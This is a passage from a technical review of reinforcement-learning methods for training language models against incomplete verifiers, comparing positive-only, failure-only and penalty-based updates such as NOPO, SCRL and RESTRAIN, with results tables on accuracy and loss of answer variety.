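Wang, Steeves and Liu also suggest clipping as a possible cause of the gap in Zhu and colleagues' results, but their measurements give this little support. They compared two rules for handling over-long responses, with average advantages that differed by about 0.4, and made four clipped updates per batch. Entropy changed at different rates under the two rules, but with exact sampling this difference was only 1% as large as with truncated sampling. Clipping could still matter over a full run, because these runs lasted 15 steps and the shift in average advantage was smaller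 than the shift from positive-only to failure-only training.

The direction of the baseline's effect can also depend on the implementation. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) calculates that a higher baseline makes the policy more deterministic when using the paper's own form of clipping on old rollouts, which is the opposite of what Chung and colleagues found.

**Division by length.** Zhu and colleagues' published loss, like that of RAFT++, divides each rollout's contribution by its length L. The two updates then differ even on average. Subtracting the failure-only update from the positive-only one gives every rollout a weight of 1/L, so the difference is

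Σ π(y) (1/L(y)) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y)/L(y)

The right side is the gradient of the average of 1/L. Positive-only training therefore pushes more strongly towards short responses than failure-only training does. Tang and colleagues found that training on successes shortened responses and training on failures lengthened them. But their published loss does not divide by length, so their result needs another explanation, such as a verifier that rewards a correct guess as much as a full solution. None of these studies tested whether dividing by length contributed to the loss of variety.

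None of them repeated the full comparison of positive-only and failure-only training with exact sampling, one update per batch and no division by length. Such a run would show how much of the difference remains when only sampling noise can cause it. Until then, the narrowing is better established than its cause, and a positive-only method with different software settings might narrow the range of solutions much less.

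### When a narrower model is worse

Less variety is not necessarily a loss if users see only one answer per question, because a model that always uses a reliable method is better than one that alternates between that method and a worse one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the positive-only model had the highest pass@1 on both AIME 2025 and AMC23, by small margins. RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO despite its lower entropy.

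Preserving variety can even cost some accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tried to protect pass@256 by stopping the weighted mix early, by skipping problems with six or more correct rollouts out of eight, and by a method of their own that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes:

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
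|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Weighted mix, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Weighted mix, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Weighted mix without easy problems | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Their own method | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Each alternative recovers some or all of the lost pass@256 but lowers pass@1 by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Someone who needs one good answer would choose the full 20 passes, but anyone who can sample many answers and check them, for example with unit tests, might prefer a model that can solve more problems in total despite its lower pass@1.

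Long training can make a model less likely to solve a problem in many attempts while barely improving its accuracy on a single attempt. In a run of standard training in the same study, average pass@1 on the two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 of 20 epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Variety matters more while training continues, because the model's next rewards depend on its next rollouts. If narrowing makes correct answers to a hard problem rarer, more groups of rollouts will contain none. A positive-only update can't learn from those groups, so the problem may drop out of training. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) notes that a verifier can compare only the alternatives the model sampled. This is consistent with the results for RAFT++, which improved quickly while the model still produced varied attempts, then slowed when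 it stopped doing so.

Variety among wrong answers seems useful too. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models improved more often on problems where their wrong answers varied than on problems where they repeated the same mistake. This is a correlation, and the variety may not have caused the improvement, since problems with one tempting mistake may be harder to learn.

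Label-free training with a gate on the majority answer depends even more on variety, because once the model stops producing a correct minority answer, that answer can't win a later vote. The evidence that a positive-only gate causes this loss is mixed. Compared with plain voting, JURY-RL's gate with zero reward clearly lowered pass@k on only one of three models. Those training runs also used GRPO, so they did not train on successes alone.

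## When penalising unverified answers helps and when it hurts

Penalising an answer moves probability to the model's other answers to the same problem, so it raises accuracy on that problem only if the penalised answer is less likely to be correct than the answers that gain probability. Penalising a program that a unit test has shown to be wrong doesn't reduce accuracy. But when a proof search has merely run out of attempts, the answer may well be correct, and penalising it could reduce accuracy.

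### How often an unproved answer is correct

By the earlier estimate, about 13% of the majority answers that Lean did not accept in the JURY-RL run were correct at the start, and about 28% at the end. The figure depends on the verifier's recall:

chance that an unaccepted majority is correct = (share of majorities that are correct × (1 − recall)) / (share of majorities not accepted)

Every row of the table except the last uses the 88% recall that Chen and colleagues measured. The last row uses 30%, the recall when the prover had only one attempt per answer.

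| Stage and recall | Correct majorities | Correct but unproved | All unaccepted majorities | Chance that an unaccepted majority is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 88% recall | 50.9% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 13% |
| Checkpoint 400, 88% recall | 67.9% | 8.1% | 29.3% | 28% |
| Start, 30% recall | 50.9% | 35.6% | 82% | 43% |

Constant recall is an assumption, but together with constant precision it matches the share of majority answers that the system accepted at both stages.

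The chance that an unverified majority answer is correct doubles during training because the model improves while the prover stays the same. As more majority answers become correct, wrong majorities that the system rejects fall from about 41% of groups to 21%, and correct ones that it fails to prove rise from 6% to 8%. A fixed penalty on unverified majorities would therefore do more harm and less good as training went on.

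Even a 13% chance of being correct is probably higher than that of the answers that would gain from the penalty. At the start of the run, 7.6% of groups had a wrong majority and a correct minority. If Lean rejected those majorities as often as other wrong ones, about 13% of the groups with an unaccepted majority had a correct minority. Usually only some of the minority rollouts in those groups were correct, so a typical minority answer was probably less likely to be correct than the unproved majority. At checkpoint 400, about 12% of the groups with an unaccepted majority had a correct minority, while 28% had a correct majority. On average, a penalty would have moved probability towards answers that were less likely to be correct.

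This counts only the immediate effect on each problem. Discouraging agreement may help later by keeping answers varied, which could explain ResZero's good results. But ResZero's penalty on the majority was usually small, and Chen and colleagues found that raising the penalty constant from 0.01 to 0.1 slightly lowered final accuracy. In the earlier group of eight, that increase would change the unverified majority's advantage from −0.06 to −0.58.

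Penalising unverified answers is safer when the verifier has accepted another answer to the same problem. If a problem has only one correct answer and Lean has verified 15, then 12 and 20 must be wrong, provided the verification is sound, so the negative advantages GRPO gives them are as reliable as the verifier's acceptances. Penalties are dangerous in groups where the verifier has accepted nothing, although under GRPO a uniform penalty takes effect there only if the software sets the advantages directly.

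### Rejections that fall on hard problems

A verifier's average error rate can hide large differences between problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A penalty that looks safe on average could therefore often lower the reward for correct answers to hard problems, and such answers are already rare.

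Training with an answer key can still penalise correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most of them rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) describes a test that used a language model to rejudge every rollout from GRPO training and compare its verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. Developers could do this during training for a sample of rejected answers to estimate directly how many are correct.

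The worst case is a topic on which the verifier rejects every answer, for example if the system can't translate any problem about diagrams into Lean. Egashira and colleagues note that training on such a topic can only plateau, because it provides no useful signal. This depends on using a method such as GRPO, which ignores groups of answers with equal rewards. If penalties were set directly, training could push the model away from its current answers on the topic, including the correct ones.

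### NOPO: learning only from rejected answers

The sample tests that programming contests publish have the opposite weakness, since they can refute a program but not prove it correct. Xu and colleagues designed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) for verifiers of this kind. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The software samples 16 rollouts and runs the verifier on each.
2. It leaves the accepted rollouts unlabelled, so they get no direct push in either direction.
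3. It lowers the probability of each rejected rollout, with a force that weakens as the rollout becomes less likely than it was under a frozen copy of the starting model.
4. It multiplies that force by the share of the group that the verifier accepted.

The third step uses a loss from research on making models forget unwanted material. Let Δ be the rollout's log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the frozen copy. The loss and the resulting downward push are

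loss = (2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

push = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

with β = 0.1. The push is 1 while both models find the rollout equally likely. It drops to 0.54 when Δ reaches −10, and to 0.24 at −20. For a rollout of 2,000 tokens, a Δ of −20 means that each token has become about 1% less likely on average. An ordinary failure-only update would keep pushing with full force.

The fourth step decides which groups matter. If the policy still equals the frozen copy, the weights are:

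| Accepted rollouts out of 16 | Weight of each rejected rollout | Combined weight | Combined weight without the fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | none in the group | 0 | 0 |

Without this step, groups in which every answer failed would get the largest updates. Xu and colleagues argue that the model can learn from such groups which answers to avoid, but not which ones to make more likely instead.

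### Does NOPO avoid reinforcing wrong answers?

Training makes accepted programs more likely even when they are left unlabelled, because some of the probability taken from rejected programs goes to accepted ones, including wrong programs that happen to pass.

On average, the two effects are initially identical. Let p again be the chance that the verifier accepts a rollout, S the average gradient of accepted rollouts and F that of rejected ones, so that pS = −(1 − p)F. While the policy still equals the frozen copy, NOPO's average update with exact sampling is

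−(15/16) × p(1 − p)F = (15/16) × p × pS = (15/16) × p∇p

The factor 15/16 appears because a rejected rollout can't count towards its own group's accepted share. The update points in the direction of ∇p, as it would if every accepted rollout were rewarded. Any advantage of NOPO must therefore come from how it weights problems, how its push fades, or the practical details that make successes and failures differ in training.

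One of those details was present in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, who sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and cut that list further to the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. Wang, Steeves and Liu proved that with this kind of truncation, negative weights initially raise entropy. This could explain part of the variety that NOPO preserved. It would also fit Xu and colleagues' report that entropy can grow out of control in long runs of all methods that rely mainly on penalties. The team therefore tested the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

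Among programs that passed the public tests, however, the share that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% after training on CodeContests with NOPO but rose with GRPO. GRPO also made the model's wrong programs more likely to pass. Before training, 8.7% of them passed. After GRPO, more than 15% must have passed, given that 37.2% of the model's programs were correct and more than 20.7% of those that passed were wrong.

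### NOPO's results

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on each of five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics, using only the incomplete verifiers, and then scored them with full test suites or answer keys. The average pass@16 was:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85 | 44.94 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 |
| Failures, plus successes at a weight of 0.1 | 50.69 | 48.84 |
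| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 |

The better method depends on how many attempts a user can make. For Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, the results were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 33.51 | 41.18 | 47.35 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 40.74 | 43.75 | 45.92 | 48.54 |
| Failures, plus successes at a weight of 0.1 | 22.39 | 37.01 | 47.63 | 56.16 | 63.60 |
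| NOPO | 26.87 | 40.58 | 50.47 | 57.89 | 66.95 |

With one attempt, GRPO scored ten points higher than NOPO, which barely improved on the untrained model. With 512 attempts, NOPO scored 18 points higher than GRPO, which fell below the untrained model. NOPO solved 40 of the 239 problems that the untrained model could not solve in 512 attempts, and failed on only two that the untrained model had solved. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 fell slightly after training, from 26.0% to 25.3%. The gains with many attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a correct program among them, and the public tests alone are not a reliable way to do that.

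Xu and colleagues tested the models on the same problems used for training, although training did not use the hidden tests. The gains also carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training.

NOPO improved little on GRPO where the verifier caught few wrong solutions. On OlympiadBench, where each model checked its own solutions and found only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 with the larger. In the other eight comparisons, NOPO led by 3.0 to 6.7 points.

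The weighting by accepted share accounts for most of the gain. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.35%, about one point above GRPO and nearly three below full NOPO. But this ablation changed the weight of every group, so it does not show that the gain comes from skipping all-failed groups. A version that weighted groups by the square root of the accepted share also skipped all-failed groups, but it kept only about a third of the gain on new programming problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that training on all-failed groups alone raised pass@256. It is still unclear whether such groups are worth using when their failures are certain.

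None of these experiments tested positive-only training, which would reward accepted rollouts and ignore the rest. The GRPO baseline also penalised rejected rollouts, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing GRPO's rewards and penalties with NOPO's weighted penalties. The nearest evidence comes from TACO, where nearly two-thirds of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. Qwen3-4B's pass@16 there was 18.4% when it learned only from failures and 18.6% when it also learned from accepted programs with a weight of 0.1. A small reward for unreliable successes therefore did no visible harm, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a full-sized reward.

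### Penalising rare and uncertain answers

Some methods penalise answers without a verifier, using the votes to guess which are wrong. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, combines a strict rule for rewarding the majority with a penalty on rare answers. With 32 votes, an answer earns a reward only if it has at least 12 votes and leads the runner-up by at least five. It is penalised only if it has fewer than four votes and the model's uncertainty when producing it, measured as entropy averaged over the rollout, was at least average. All other answers stay unlabelled.

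The reward for a rewarded answer is its share of the vote, and the reward for a penalised one is its share minus 0.125. A small extra term favours answers the model produced with more certainty, and GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages.

The rule does not protect a correct minority against a strong wrong majority. In the 18/10/4 group, the wrong answer leads the correct one by eight votes, so it gets the reward. If the four stray rollouts all gave different answers and were all uncertain, the advantages would be +0.88 for the wrong majority, −1.04 for the correct answer and −1.36 for the strays, ignoring the small certainty term. The plain consensus reward gives the correct answer −1.13, which is only slightly worse.

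SCRL makes more difference when votes are scattered. In the group with five votes for a wrong answer, two for the correct one and 25 other errors, no answer earns a reward. Suppose the 25 errors are all different and 15 are uncertain enough for a penalty. Each of those 15 rollouts gets an advantage of −1.06, and each of the other 17 gets +0.94. The correct answer gains, but so does the wrong five-vote answer, because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group average. If the model was also uncertain about the correct answer, SCRL penalises that answer too.

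In the ablation with Qwen2.5-3B, the penalties mattered more than any other part of the method:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Without penalties | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Penalties on all rare answers, certain or not | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| Reward for every majority answer | 3.9 | 41.8 |

The 7.2-point difference on AIME in the first column is only about two problems out of 30. Penalising all rare answers also helped on AMC, and sparing the more certain ones helped further, but the differences were smaller.

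The paper reports that SCRL's penalties on AMC almost always went to wrong answers, but this is only partly reassuring because most rare answers are wrong anyway. In the five-vote group, penalising every answer with fewer than four votes would be right for 25 of 27 rollouts, or 93%, but it would also penalise the only two correct ones. Correct rollouts had lower average entropy than wrong ones, at 0.208 versus 0.288 on AIME 2024, with a smaller gap of 0.245 versus 0.272 on MATH-500. These averages include correct answers that were common, so they don't show that certainty can pick out a correct answer that is rare.

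With 64 votes per problem, SCRL did worse than TTRL when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MinervaMath, scoring 29.5% against 33.5%. According to the paper, this happened because the model lacked physics knowledge and because correct answers came in several forms, such as different roundings, which split their votes. Few answers then reached the threshold for a reward. This splitting could also leave a correct answer with so few votes that it was penalised.

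There is some evidence that SCRL narrows the model less than plain voting (TTRL) does. After training on AIME 2025, the same model's pass@16 on AMC fell from 67.5% to 60.2% with SCRL and to 54.2% with TTRL.

### Penalising whole groups that disagree

A blunter rule penalises every answer when few rollouts agree. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, sample 16 rollouts per problem. If no answer appears at least three times, they assume that all the answers are wrong and set every rollout's advantage to −1. Otherwise, they treat each distinct answer as correct in turn and average the resulting losses, giving more weight to more common answers. Throughout training, they also give less weight to problems on which the untrained model's answers were less consistent.

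They intend the penalty to make the model explore other lines of reasoning, but its average effect is different. Since the penalty applies only to groups with scattered answers, the identity ∇π = π∇log π gives, for exact sampling and one update per batch,

average update ∝ −∇ P(no answer gets three votes)

Training therefore makes scattered groups rarer, so it favours agreement whether or not the answer is correct. If a wrong answer has two votes and the correct one has one, the easiest way to reach three votes is usually to repeat the wrong answer more often. If the software reuses each batch for several updates, the penalty also pushes the policy away from the sampled rollouts, which may encourage exploration.

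The results were strong but sensitive to the settings. Trained on 14,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for TTRL, 51.4% with an answer key and 38.0% before training. Changing the size of the penalty or the number of votes needed to avoid it gave these averages:

| Penalty (three votes needed) | Average | Votes needed (penalty of 1) | Average |
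|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7 | 2 | 42.5 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 3 | 51.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 5 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 8 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 37.9 | | |

With a penalty of 0, scattered groups contribute nothing, so the left half of the table directly compares zero reward with a penalty. A well-chosen penalty beat zero by 9.3 points, but one twice as large did worse than zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that large penalties suppress correct but rare reasoning. Requiring more votes carries the same risk, because the penalty then applies to groups that are more likely to contain a correct answer.

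Such a sharp peak is a reason for caution. The table's scores come from the same benchmarks as the headline result, so some of the lead may come from choosing the settings that happened to do best on them. About 40% of the gain over a penalty of 0 comes from one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the score rose from 58.3% to 80.9%. The run that required eight votes also has exactly the same scores on all six benchmarks as a run in a different ablation, so one of the two may be a copying error.

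### Matching the update to the verifier

The choice of update depends on two probabilities: that an accepted answer is correct, and that a rejected one is. Both can change as the model improves, so a developer would need to measure them again during training. The evidence supports a different update for each combination:

| Reliable verdicts | Example | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | Lean with a limited proof search | Reward verified answers and penalise different answers in the same group. If the verifier accepts nothing, apply no penalty. |
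| Rejection only | Public tests for a programming contest | Penalise rejected answers, with a limit on the push, and give accepted ones little or no reward. |
| Both | An answer key with an accurate comparison | Reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones, with more weight on the failures if variety matters. |
| Neither | A model that judges its own answers poorly, or votes alone | Reward only strong agreement, keep any penalties small or narrowly targeted, and compare the result with an answer key on a sample of problems. |
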